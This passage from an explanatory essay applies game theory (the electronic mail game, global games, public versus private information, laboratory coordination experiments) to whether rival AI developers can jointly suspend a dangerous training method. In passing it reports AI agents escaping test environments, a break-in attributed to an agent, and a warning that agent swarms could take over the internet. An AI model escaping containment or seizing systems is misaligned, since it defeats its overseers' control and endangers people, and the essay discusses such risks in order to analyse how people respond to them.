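The induction also depends on the confirmations. If s is again 4 and A's computer sends one report that needs no reply, A is 99% sure that it arrives. If B suspends on receiving it, suspending is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.9 to A, and suspending in return is worth 4 to B. Both developers then suspend in 99% of real incidents. With confirmations, the same network produced no joint action even when it carried a hundred messages.

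The extra information that replies provide in the mail game makes joint action harder. When A expects no reply, it learns nothing from silence and remains 99% confident that B received its message. In the mail game A normally gets a reply, so silence cuts that confidence to below 50%. This happens in only about 2% of incidents, but B has to allow for what A does in those cases, and A has to allow for B's response, so the doubt spreads to all other incidents.

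Confirmations don't prevent joint action if everyone knows which one is the last. Suppose B confirms the report once and A never replies. A can suspend only if it gets the confirmation, and B can suspend as soon as it has the report, since it is 99% sure that its confirmation will arrive. B then expects a payoff of 3.9, and A gets 4. Rubinstein noticed that limiting the number of messages restores joint action. The developer that sends the last permitted message expects no answer, so it doesn't take silence as a sign that its message was lost.

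Morris and Shin therefore describe generals who relied on endless confirmations as "exceptionally foolish". They also identify two features of the parties that are necessary for the failure, one of which is that neither can commit in advance. Before any incident, A and B would both like a binding rule under which A suspends after every real incident and B after every report, because it would be worth 3.9 to A and 3.96 to B per real incident. If the rule is not binding, it breaks down only because A would rather back out when no confirmation comes.

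The other is a conflict of interest over who takes the risk. In the running example, a developer that keeps training while its rival suspends loses nothing. If a regulator fines it 6, it does as badly as the rival that suspended. Each developer then needs only 37.5% confidence that the other will suspend, and A will suspend without a confirmation. The fine works by making the risk of suspending alone less one-sided, so it can be too small to force a developer to suspend whatever its rival does.

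Uncertain delays can do as much harm as missing messages. Morris and Shin consider generals whose single message always arrives, either at once or slightly late, and who incur a loss for every moment they attack alone. Suppose A sends B an undated report, B plans to suspend a day after receiving it, and payoffs accrue continuously. A day after sending the report, A thinks there is an even chance that B has begun. Suspending then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so A prefers to wait until B must have started. B reasons the same way about A. Each wants to start no earlier than the other, and no pair of starting times satisfies both, so neither ever starts. A fixed date would remove the problem, which makes deadlines more valuable between rivals than between computers that follow instructions.

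### Common p-belief

Counting layers of knowledge is a poor way to measure how close two companies are to common knowledge. After a hundred messages, A and B are close to it by that count but still cannot act together, whereas they can after a single message with no reply, which gives them very few layers.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure. An event is common p-belief if each party gives it a probability of at least p, gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Each layer can therefore contain some doubt. As with Aumann's definition, there is a short test. The event is common p-belief if the true state belongs to a set of states that meets two conditions. In every state of the set, everyone must give a probability of at least p to the event, and everyone must also give a probability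 of at least p to being in the set.

A and B need common p-belief with p = 0.6. With the single report, the set contains just the state in which A sent the report and it arrived. In that state, B is certain of it and A is 99% sure, so the incident is common 0.99-belief. No set meets even the 0.6 threshold in the mail game. Any set of incident states has one with the fewest messages. In that state, one of the developers thinks it more likely than not that its last message was lost, which would put the true state outside the set. The incident is therefore never common 0.6-belief, however many messages arrive.

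Morris and Shin give the general rule for parties with a finite number of options. If a pattern of behaviour is stable when the payoffs are common knowledge, and each party would do strictly worse by departing from it, then it is also stable when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. The rule doesn't guarantee that the parties will choose that pattern, so A and B may still both wait.

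Suppose that the developers learn of incidents only from a regulator's bulletin, and that each reads any given issue with probability 0.95, independently of the other. A developer that has read about an incident is 95% sure that its rival has too. If the rival suspends whenever it reads about an incident, suspending has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = 3.5. The bulletin lets the developers act together, which the chain of confirmations doesn't do, even though a developer misses the bulletin five times as often as the network loses a message in the mail game.

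If each developer reads the bulletin with probability r, suspending is worth 10r − 6, so a bulletin with a readership below 0.6 can't support joint action at s = 4. Each developer's decision depends on how likely it thinks the other is to read the bulletin. Even if both read every issue, they will both wait if each suspects that the other usually ignores it.

The required readership rises with the number of parties. Suppose that several developers face the same payoffs and that a suspension works only if all of them join. A reader must be at least 60% sure that every other developer has read the bulletin. A readership of 0.95 meets this condition for up to ten developers, because 0.95⁹ is 0.63. A readership of 0.8 meets it for at most three.

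But common p-belief is not enough for every kind of response. Morris and Shin describe two generals in peacetime who want to meet on a long street, ideally at the open-air bar at one end when it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end when it is wet. One can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. Each cares most about being where the other is, so each moves slightly towards the place where the other would go if the forecast were wrong. Each general's best reply is to leave only (1 − 2ε) times as much distance between his dry-day and wet-day positions as the other leaves. Repeating this shrinks the distance to zero, so in equilibrium they both go to the same spot whatever the weather, even if the forecast is 99% accurate.

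An AI agreement could face the same difficulty if it asked each company to slow down in proportion to the severity of an incident, and each company mainly wanted to match its rivals. The argument depends on companies having a continuous range of options, so that they lose almost nothing if they deviate slightly. They can't make such small adjustments when the choice is whether or not to suspend a particular training method, which is a reason to agree on a few fixed measures in advance.

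### Do real decision-makers reason like this?

Rubinstein found his own result hard to believe. He suspected the problem was that the analysis relies on mathematical induction, which people don't use when they think about one another.

*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) turns that suspicion into a theory in which each player can reason only a limited number of steps and believes that others can reason fewer. In a simple case, a naive developer suspends as soon as it knows of an incident, and a developer that reasons k steps ahead assumes its rival reasons k − 1 steps ahead. If both developers reason one step ahead, A waits for one confirmation and B still acts on the report alone. If both reason four steps ahead, A waits for two confirmations and B waits for three messages, and they would suspend together in 95% of real incidents.

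In this simple case, the number of messages needed keeps rising slowly as players reason more deeply. But Strzalecki proves that, under fairly general assumptions on players' beliefs about each other, one finite number of messages is enough for everyone, however deeply they reason. Deep thinkers who expect to meet mostly shallower ones, who in turn expect to meet still shallower ones, end up following the shallowest. The result still holds if some players reason without limit, as long as there aren't too many of them.

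This is a good reason to doubt that two companies would fail to coordinate after a first exchange of emails, as the induction implies. It is a weaker reason for doubt over a long series of incidents. Strzalecki cites an experiment in which players at first coordinated after a few messages, but wanted more messages each time they repeated the game, until they could no longer coordinate. Companies with strategy departments and a history of dealing with each other may be more like those experienced players.

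Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, raises a different objection that applies even to players who reason perfectly. He argues that any sensible theory should allow that the generals could rationally attack after seventeen messages. The induction rules this out only because it assumes that the generals are rational and also have common belief in each other's rationality. Lederman drops the assumption of common belief and constructs cases in which both players are rational, each is certain that the other is, and they act together after a few messages. It is enough that, at some level of their beliefs about each other's beliefs, one of them can't rule out a player who acts regardless.

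The running example shows how little it takes. Suppose B thinks A may be a safety-first company that suspends after any real incident, whatever it expects B to do. An ordinary A suspends only if it receives a confirmation. When B has the report and nothing more, it gives 0.4975 to an ordinary A having received the confirmation. If B puts the chance of a safety-first A at 20.4% or more, its total confidence that A will suspend reaches 60%, and B suspends. An ordinary A that has received a confirmation can predict this, so it suspends as well. A need not actually be a safety-first company for this to work. (Nor would such a company have to be irrational, since it might simply care less about losing ground.)

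One possible reply to Lederman is that people who act after a few messages are making a mistake. He answers that much ordinary cooperation would then be a mistake too, which is a serious drawback for a theory of what it makes sense to do. Another possible reply is that a few messages do create common belief, because people stop keeping track of who knows what. He grants that this may be true of some people, but argues that a general who has kept careful track can still reasonably conclude that anyone who has received three messages will attack.

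Lederman's argument seems to show that well-informed rivals can rationally act without common knowledge, so a missing layer of mutual knowledge does not prove that they were bound to fail. But while some doubts about a rival's character can encourage joint action, others can prevent it. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is a race-first company that never suspends. Even with a single report and no replies, A's confidence that B will suspend is then at most 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, and A waits. Given how AI companies talk about each other, doubts that prevent action are probably at least as common as those that encourage it.

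Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the coordination failure in the mail game persists with more realistic timing of messages, and that it can affect larger groups whose public meetings never include everyone. It may persist even when the parties choose whether to communicate. These results address the objection that the mail game is irrelevant because two companies could agree not to send endless confirmations. Some differences in what companies know also arise without anyone designing them. Morris and Shin point out that if two parties each get a slightly inaccurate private reading of how much is at stake, the consequences are the same as those of the chain of confirmations, even though no message is lost.

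## Private readings, public announcements and the threshold for acting

Two developers that test for the same danger separately rarely get the same result. Developer A might put the severity at 4.1 and developer B at 3.8, without either seeing the other's figure. Each is then slightly unsure what the other knows, even though no message has been lost. Game theorists call this a global game, a coordination game in which each party sees the state of the world through a slightly different private reading. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the idea and showed that when two players each have two options, such readings leave only one reasonable outcome, however small the errors become.

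### Deriving the threshold

As before, each party gets s if both suspend, s − 10 if it suspends alone and 0 if it waits. If s were common knowledge, both would wait when s was below 0, and each would suspend when s was above 10, even if the other waited. Between 0 and 10, both suspending and both waiting would be stable.

Suppose each developer sees only its own reading, which is s plus an error, and has no idea beforehand how large s is likely to be. A natural plan is to suspend whenever the reading is above some cutoff. Suppose both choose a cutoff of 3, and A's reading is exactly 3. B's reading is as likely to be above A's as below it, so A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will suspend. But at a severity of 3, A needs to be 70% confident (the threshold from earlier, 1 − s/10). So A waits, and it also waits at readings slightly above 3. B can predict this and raises its own cutoff, which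 gives A a reason to raise its cutoff again. The cutoffs stop rising only when they reach 5, where the confidence required, 1 − s/10, is 50%.

This argument assumes that both developers use a cutoff. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives a proof without this assumption. Suppose the gap between the two readings has a standard deviation of 1.

1. A developer with a reading below 0 waits, because it expects to lose by suspending even if its rival joins in.
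2. The most A can hope for is therefore that B suspends at every reading above 0. Even then, if A's reading is 1, it sees a 16% chance that B's is below 0, and suspending is worth 1 − 10 × 0.16 = −0.6. A does better to wait at every reading below about 1.2.
3. B reasons the same way, so the most A can now hope for is that B suspends above 1.2. In that case, A waits below 2.0.
4. Further rounds raise the figure to 2.6, 3.1 and 3.5, and it keeps climbing towards 5.

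The same reasoning also works downwards from 10, the figure above which a developer would suspend alone. That figure falls to 8.8, then to 8.0, and continues towards 5. The only plan left is to suspend above 5 and wait below it.

For the incident in the running example, where s = 4, each developer has about an 8% chance of reading more than 5, so the chance that both suspend is below 1%. More precise tests would reduce that chance further. If the errors were a tenth of the size, neither developer would ever get a reading as high as 5. Each would know that s was very close to 4, that its rival knew this too, and that both would gain by acting together, but they would still wait. More precise tests make a joint suspension more likely only when s is above the threshold. At s = 6, they raise the chance from 85% to near certainty.

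Van Damme and Carlsson identified the surviving outcome as "risk-dominant", a term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game like this one, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. At s = 4, suspending requires 60% confidence, but even odds give only 50%, so waiting is risk-dominant even though both developers would prefer to suspend together. The electronic mail game had almost the same threshold, about 5.03, because a sender that got no reply also faced roughly even odds.

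Rubinstein doubted that people reason by long inductions, but developers don't need to do so here. Morris and Shin point out that a very simple procedure gives the same answer: estimate the severity, treat every level of participation by the others as equally likely, and do whatever is best on that assumption. A cautious executive might do this without having heard of game theory. (How closely people follow it in the laboratory is a separate matter.)

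With more than two developers, the threshold depends on how many have to join. It stays at 5 for any number of developers if the loss from acting shrinks in proportion to the share of rivals that also act, but it rises with the number of developers if a suspension works only when everyone joins. In that second case, a developer whose reading is exactly at the threshold considers its reading equally likely to hold any rank among the n readings, so it sees a 1/n chance that all the others are higher. The threshold is therefore 10(1 − 1/n), which is 8 for five developers and 9 for ten.

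Real developers also differ in size and in the quality of their tests, and they can do more than suspend or wait. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a single outcome still survives with many players and many options, but that it can depend on fine details of the errors in their readings. The figure of 5 is therefore specific to the example. More generally, rivals can all want to act and still fail to do so across a wide range of severity.

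### What the threshold depends on

Joint action fails below a severity of 5 because the warning might be a false alarm, and the upward chain of reasoning starts from that possibility. It succeeds above 5 because the danger might be so grave that a developer would suspend alone. If nobody thought any rival would ever do that, waiting would be stable at every severity.

The argument also assumes that the gain from suspending rises with severity and with the number of others that suspend. The first assumption may fail for AI because a training method that produces agents capable of escaping may also produce the most capable agents. A developer that suspended alone could then lose more ground as the danger grew, and the threshold, which is half that loss, would rise as the evidence got worse. The second assumption fails if a rival's suspension makes it more profitable to keep training, as in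 a prisoner's dilemma.

Morris and Shin's 1998 model of currency attacks suggests how to lower the threshold. In the model, speculators can break a fixed exchange rate only if enough of them attack at once. When each has a private reading of the state of the economy, there is a single level below which they all attack. Larger foreign reserves make an attack less likely. When the readings are precise, they do so entirely by changing what speculators expect of one another, and the government never has to use the extra reserves to defeat an actual attack.

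Suppose a regulator promises to pay 4 to any developer that suspends alone. The loss from acting alone falls from 10 to 6 and, by the same logic, the threshold falls from 5 to 3. Both developers would then suspend at s = 4. If their readings were precise, the regulator would almost never have to pay, since neither would be left suspending alone.

### What a public announcement changes

The result also holds only if the parties have little public information. Suppose a regulator measures the severity precisely and announces to both developers that it is 4. Their private readings no longer matter, and it is again stable for both to suspend or for both to wait. When the severity is between 0 and 5, the announcement makes a joint suspension possible but doesn't ensure it. When it is between 5 and 10, developers that would certainly have suspended on their private readings could now both end up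 waiting. A regulator therefore has good reason to say what it expects developers to do when it announces its findings.

Real announcements contain errors as well. Morris and Shin work out how precise a public report must be to make more than one outcome stable. If each private reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the public report's error must have a standard deviation below about 1.7. A vaguer report leaves a single threshold but can move it a long way. Applying their formula to a report with a standard deviation of 2 gives these results:

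| Severity in the public report | Lowest estimate at which a developer suspends | Chance that a given developer suspends when s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 7.3 | Almost none |
| **5** | 5.0 | 16% |
| **6** | 2.7 | 98% |

The report in this example is less accurate than the developers' own tests, and each developer gives it only a fifth of the weight when estimating the severity. It still has a large effect because both developers have seen it, so each can use it to judge what the other is thinking. If the report gives a severity of 4 and A measures 7, A will guess that B measured something lower than 7 and become wary of acting.

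In the table, an accurate report of 4 prevents the response that both developers want, while a report that is too high by mistake brings it about. An evaluator that understood this would be tempted to exaggerate. But developers that expected exaggeration would discount its reports, and the evaluator would lose much of its influence over time.

Developers could instead publish their own readings. Morris and Shin consider a case where each player gains slightly whenever the other acts, whether or not it acts itself. Each would then like to persuade the other to act even when it plans to wait, so they can't rely on honest reports to reach the best outcome. Without that benefit, honest reporting can work. Rival AI companies probably do benefit from each other's actions, since a competitor's suspension may bring them customers. B therefore has a reason to discount A's warnings that doesn't apply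 to warnings from an evaluator that sells no models.

### Publicity, reach and who sees whom informed

The evaluator's confidential emails reached both developers but lacked publicity, because neither developer knew that the other had received one. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe tested how much publicity matters in television advertising. Some goods, such as computers or the beer people take to parties, are more attractive to a buyer if other people buy them too. Several minor programmes can reach as many households as one hit, but viewers of the hit know that many others are watching. Companies that sell these "social" goods should therefore be willing to pay extra to advertise on the hit.

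Chwe's data on 119 brands from 1988 and 1989 fit this. The social brands paid an average of $10.20 per thousand households and the others $5.40. Much of that gap reflected the kinds of viewers the brands wanted. After adjusting for demographics and for the share of households each campaign reached in a month, Chwe still found a premium of $1.17, or around 20%. The evidence is suggestive at best, because 13 of the 18 social brands were beers. Chwe acknowledges that the premium may have more to do with beer drinkers than with publicity.

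A field study in Mexico comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes how Eric Arias tested, in a rural community in Oaxaca, an audio soap opera that opposed violence against women. The soap opera had a significant effect on people's attitudes when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but not when they listened at home on a CD player. The content was the same in each case, but people at a meeting can also discuss what they hear, so common knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

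Where no public channel exists, the pattern of private contacts matters. An example from Chwe also applies to four developers, each willing to suspend if at least three of the four, itself included, do so. In each contact, two developers tell each other that they are willing.

- **Square:** A talks to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. A knows that it, B and D are willing, which makes three. But A has no idea whether C is willing, and if C isn't, then B knows of only two willing developers and will wait. A can't count on B, or on D for the same reason, so it waits. The others are in the same position, and nobody suspends.
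- **Kite:** A, B and C all talk to one another, and D talks only to C. A knows that B and C are willing, and also that each of them knows about the other. The same goes for B and C, so all three suspend.

Both networks have four links, and in both A exchanges information with exactly two rivals. A gets a different result in the kite because its two contacts there are also in contact with each other. An evaluator that can't address everyone at once should therefore brief developers in overlapping groups, or at least tell each one whom else it has briefed.

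Developers can coordinate without common knowledge among all of them. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, found that the minimal networks that allow coordination sort people into stages, from initial adopters to late ones. People in later stages need to know about earlier stages, but common knowledge is necessary only within each stage. If one developer were willing to suspend regardless of what its rivals did, it could go first, and the next group would only need to hear about it and have common knowledge among themselves.

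### The cost of a mistaken public signal

When two developers make separate errors, one may catch what the other misses, but an error in a public report misleads both. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that such shared errors can make public information harmful, even when everyone uses it rationally.

In their model, many parties each want their action to match the true state of the world, and also to match what the others do. For AI, the action could be how far each developer slows down a type of training. Let r be the weight that a developer puts on matching the others, x its own reading of the danger, and y the public one. The precision of a reading is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public reading has precision α and private ones have precision β, each developer slows down by

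(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

A developer that cared only about the danger would weight each reading by its precision. The factor 1 − r reduces the weight on a developer's private reading. If the two readings are equally precise and r is 3/4, the public reading y gets 80% of the weight instead of 50%. This is sensible for each developer, since y is the best guide to what the others will do, but it increases the effect of any error in y.

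Morris and Shin measure social welfare by how closely actions match the true state. With r at 3/4, and the average squared error set to 1 when there is no public reading, the formula gives:

| Precision of the public reading compared with a private one | Average squared error in the actions |
|---|---|
| **No public reading** | 1.00 |
| **One-eighth** | 1.33 |
| **Half** | 1.00 |
| **Equal** | 0.68 |
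| **Double** | 0.41 |

A poor public reading is therefore worse than none. Making it slightly more precise does harm exactly when α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). Morris and Shin add that parties that rely on the public reading have less reason to gather private information. Developers that followed an evaluator's bulletin might run fewer tests of their own, leaving nobody well placed to notice the bulletin's mistakes.

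In *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), the economist Lars Svensson accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion, that the model supports transparency. He observed that (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than one-eighth. This means more precise public information can do harm only if parties care more about matching each other than about the truth, and the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of a private one. He thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster. A public reading that is as precise as a private one is also always better than none.

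Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but gave two reasons for caution. First, a public reading needs at least 2r − 1 times the precision of a private one to be better than silence, which is demanding when r is near 1 (90% when r is 0.95). Second, public and private readings may share an error. In one example, an authority can publish either its best estimate, which shares an error with everyone's private readings, or a cruder one with twice the error variance but no shared error. The best estimate leaves an average squared error of 0.39, and the cruder one leaves 0.35. Svensson replied with a milder version of the example in which publishing the best estimate helps.

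Svensson's case is somewhat weaker for AI than for central banking, because a developer knows much more about its own models than a regulator does. But one-eighth is still a low threshold. An evaluator that has read the logs should easily exceed it, though an anonymous post about a rogue agent might not. Shared errors seem a more serious worry. If an evaluator and every developer use the same test suite and it misses a problem, a public all-clear would repeat the mistake each of them had already made and make them more confident in it.

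The conclusion also depends on how welfare is measured. Morris and Shin treat matching the others as a zero-sum contest with no value to society as a whole. That may describe companies that copy each other's precautions to avoid standing out, but it doesn't describe A and B, whose suspension protects people only if both take part. Svensson notes that other economists found public information more beneficial when they changed the model, for example by making joint investment more productive. By contrast, James and Lawler's *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (2007) finds the case against disclosure considerably stronger when the central bank can also act on the economy directly. A regulator with the power to halt training would similarly have less need to steer developers through announcements.

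### False alarms about AI

With only private readings, A and B would hardly ever suspend over a false alarm, because both tests would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. A trusted public alarm removes that protection. If both suspend whenever it sounds, each loses 2 for every false alarm.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, with s = 4 if it is and −2 if it isn't. Suspending together is then worth 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, so an alarm is worth acting on only if it is real more than a third of the time. When alarms are less reliable, a developer also needs to be more confident that its rival will join in. The required confidence is 1.2 − 0.6p, which is 66% if nine alarms in ten are real and 90% if only half are. If each developer reads a regulator's bulletin with probability 0.95, as in the earlier example, the alarms must be real at least 42% of the time. If that probability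 falls to 0.8, they must be real at least two-thirds of the time. A regulator can therefore tolerate more false alarms if developers are confident that their rivals read its bulletins.

Developers will disagree about p. In September 2026, Amodei cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares such warnings to predictions after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilization, and to Hans Morgenthau's warning in 1979 that the world was moving inexorably towards nuclear war. These failed predictions are a fair reason to doubt broad forecasts of catastrophe. They have much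 less bearing on a report that a particular training method produces agents that escape, because other organisations can repeat the tests.

People can interpret even a well-documented incident differently. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, described the Hugging Face break-in as essentially an agent carrying out a cybersecurity task in a poorly secured test environment, according to IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026). Gomez didn't deny that it happened, but on his reading the remedy is a better test environment, which a company can build without anyone else's agreement. A developer that takes the incident more seriously still has to work out how many of its rivals agree with Gomez. Publishing the logs, along with each company's own assessment of them, might help it find out, but repeating the alarm more loudly won't.

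## Laboratory experiments on shared knowledge and coordination

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell two people the same fact and vary only what each knows about the other's knowledge, which nobody can do in a real AI incident. Experiments are therefore the most direct test of whether common knowledge changes what people do, although most participants are students or online workers playing for small sums.

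### Private, shared and public information

In 2014, the psychologists Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker ran four coordination experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant could work alone for a safe payoff or try for a larger one, which required a partner to make the same choice. Some participants learned of the larger payoff privately. Others learned of it from a messenger who told both partners, which gave them a few layers of shared knowledge, or from a loudspeaker that announced it to both at once. More people took the risk after the loudspeaker announcement than in either of the other conditions. Children seem to respond similarly. In Deutchman and McAuliffe's *Children Use Common Knowledge to Solve Coordination Problems* (2023), 133 American children aged six to nine faced a similar two-player problem,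 and even six-year-olds could use common knowledge to solve it.

A loudspeaker announcement might coordinate people without any of them reasoning about the others' beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that corals coordinate their spawning by the full moon. To test whether people do reason about each other's beliefs, they asked participants what the characters in a story would believe. In one story, Edward and Sally both know about a car crash. In one version, they watch it together. In the other, Sally hears about it from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, and Edward doesn't know that Sally knows.

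When the characters witnessed an event together, the 60 participants were 88% confident, on average, that Edward believed it had happened. They were still 73% confident that he held a belief about it with six layers of "she knows that I know". A further study showed cartoons to 57 people and asked whether a belief with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, would be justified. After a public event, 90% agreed that it would, compared with 18% when the two characters had each seen the event without seeing each other. People apparently treat a public event as a reason to assume as many layers as they need, rather than working through them one at a time. This is close to Lewis's account of common knowledge.

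People also assume layers of knowledge that aren't there. When the characters had only private knowledge, participants were still 30% to 36% confident that the characters had beliefs about each other's beliefs. While designing the study, two of the three researchers also credited characters with an extra layer, until the third noticed. A developer that has received a confidential warning could easily overestimate how much its rival knows, and suspend alone.

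Publicity may also discourage action when one volunteer is enough. Suppose several developers notice the same rogue agent and only one needs to report it to the regulator. Each would rather another developer did it. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) studied this kind of problem, known as a volunteer's dilemma. When participants had common knowledge that somebody needed help, they showed the classic bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help when more people could. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to strategic calculation, and think a mere dilution of responsibility may not explain it.

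According to an article in Behavioral Scientist, the stable solution is for each person to volunteer with a probability that depends on what they stand to lose and on the number of others. Suppose a developer would lose a fifth as much by reporting as it would if nobody reported. With two developers, each reports with probability 0.8, and there is a 4% chance that neither does. With five, each reports with probability 0.33, and the chance that nobody does rises to 13%. A rule that names who must report would help more here than a more prominent announcement.

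### How many layers people use

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, used a game with players arranged in a ring to measure how far people reason about one another. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's, and one player has an option that is best whatever anyone else does. The player next to them can work out what to do by assuming that the first player will take that option. The next player along has to assume that this neighbour will reason that way, and so on. Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational about their own payoffs and 71% also believed that others were rational. Only 44% also believed that others held this belief, and 22% reasoned at least one layer further.

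The induction that stops A and B in the electronic mail game needs the same layers. If people reasoned equally far in both games, 93% of As would see that they should wait when there was no incident, and 71% of Bs would wait without a report because they expected this. Only 44% of As would follow the argument for waiting without a confirmation. If the other 56% suspended, a B that had the report but no reply could put A's chance of suspending at 78%, well above the 60% it needs. The induction would stall after a few steps. (This is only an illustration, since people may reason to different depths in different games.)

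Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested a more everyday version of the problem. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that their colleague will arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry that their colleague will arrive at 8:50 and have that worry. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only plan that never separates them is always to go to the office.

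Hardly anyone always went to the office. In the main experiment, 680 online workers started with $10 each and lost up to $9.21 whenever they and their partner went to different places. Always going to the office would have left each player with $9.80 after ten rounds, but on average they kept $2.36, and only 14% of pairs finished with any money. Across all 802 participants, including 122 students on AI courses in Denmark, about 90% chose the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. Afterwards, fewer than 4% said there was no safe time to go to the canteen. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both colleagues were early enough.

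Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few layers of shared knowledge for common knowledge. That may be right, but the players' choices were more sensible than their earnings suggest. A player who arrives at 8:10 and goes to the office will almost always end up alone, because almost every colleague goes to the canteen. For a player who arrives at 8:50, the colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:40 or 9:00. Colleagues who arrive at 8:40 choose the canteen nine times in ten, and those who arrive at 9:00 choose the office, so the canteen is the right choice 45% of the time and the office 55%. With odds that close, many people will risk the canteen, and the doubt at 8:50 doesn't spread to players who arrive earlier.

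This suggests that A and B would probably try to act together after one or two messages, rather than never acting, as in the mail game. The more likely failure is that one suspends while the other waits, because they need slightly different numbers of messages before they act.

Experience might change this, but the evidence is mixed. The canteen players didn't learn to avoid the problem in 10 rounds, and the students who played 30 didn't either. In the experiment that Strzalecki cites, however, coordination did break down with repetition. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested versions of the mail game in which players choose whether to send messages or have to pay for them. The economists Binmore and Samuelson had predicted that either change would make players take more notice of the messages. Kawagoe and Takizawa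 found little sign of this and some results that contradicted it, so giving companies a choice about whether to reply may not fix a bad system of confirmations.

### One reading for everyone, or one each

The theory of global games predicts that small differences between private signals can decide whether a group acts. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared private signals with public ones in a game modelled on currency attacks, and found that behaviour differed only slightly between the two.

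Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 players each, with 345 students in all. Every player chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50, and a risky one, which paid Y if enough others chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and it corresponds to severity in the case of A and B. A higher Y increased the reward and reduced the number of players who had to take the risk for it to pay. In the most common version, that number was ten of the 15 when Y was 40, but only five when Y was 60. In 13 sessions, everyone saw the exact value of Y. In the other 12, each player saw a private reading of Y that could be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

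Nearly all the players settled on a cutoff and took the risk above it. These are the averages in the most common version:

| Safe payoff | Stable cutoffs in theory, public readings | Average cutoff, public readings | Cutoff in theory, private readings | Average cutoff, private readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | Anything from 20 to 76 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| **50** | Anything from 50 to 76 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

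With private readings, the theory's prediction was almost exactly right when the safe payoff was 20 and much too pessimistic when it was 50. Public readings made people somewhat more willing to choose the risky option. Across all versions, the value of Y at which that option began to succeed was 2.45 points lower with public readings, which made success about three percentage points more likely. An earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, with only five possible values, found no significant difference between public and private readings.

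The theory did not predict a large gain from public readings, so this result doesn't show that common knowledge hardly matters. The theory predicted that groups with public readings could settle on almost any cutoff within a wide range, which would make them hard to predict. But their cutoffs varied no more from group to group than those of groups with private readings.

The most likely reason is that each player could see Y but not what the other 14 would do. Players faced this uncertainty in both conditions, and using a cutoff is a reasonable response to it. Heinemann and colleagues could explain most of the cutoffs in the public sessions by assuming that each player expected each of the others to take the risk about two-thirds of the time, although they arrived at this figure after seeing the data. They also doubt that players reason through more than about three layers of belief. If they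 are right, most players never reach the deeper layers at which public and private readings differ in theory.

Public readings helped people agree. Players who shared a reading made fewer choices they regretted once they saw the result, and these choices became rarer as players gained experience. With private readings, the rate stayed at about one choice in ten, and most of those mistakes were unavoidable because the readings were wrong.

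This suggests that an evaluator's public severity score would make A and B only slightly more willing to suspend, unless it also changed what each expected the other to do. Even an uninformative signal can change those expectations. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, showed players random signals that had no bearing on their payoffs. The players came to follow the signals when these were public and easy to notice, but less so when they also had private ones. An official alarm could therefore become a cue to suspend even if it contained little useful information, which would help in a real emergency but cause an unnecessary suspension in a false one.

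### Doubt about the danger and doubt about one another

Players in the experiments so far were told what they stood to gain. In a real emergency, the parties may not know how much caution is enough, and this uncertainty can prevent cooperation even if they trust one another's information completely.

Suppose ten developers must together buy enough safeguards to prevent a disaster. Each safeguard costs its buyer 1, and a disaster would cost each developer 50.

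- **The requirement is known to be 100 units.** If each buys 10, a developer that drops out saves 10 and loses 50. All buying is stable, and so is nobody buying, which makes this a coordination game.
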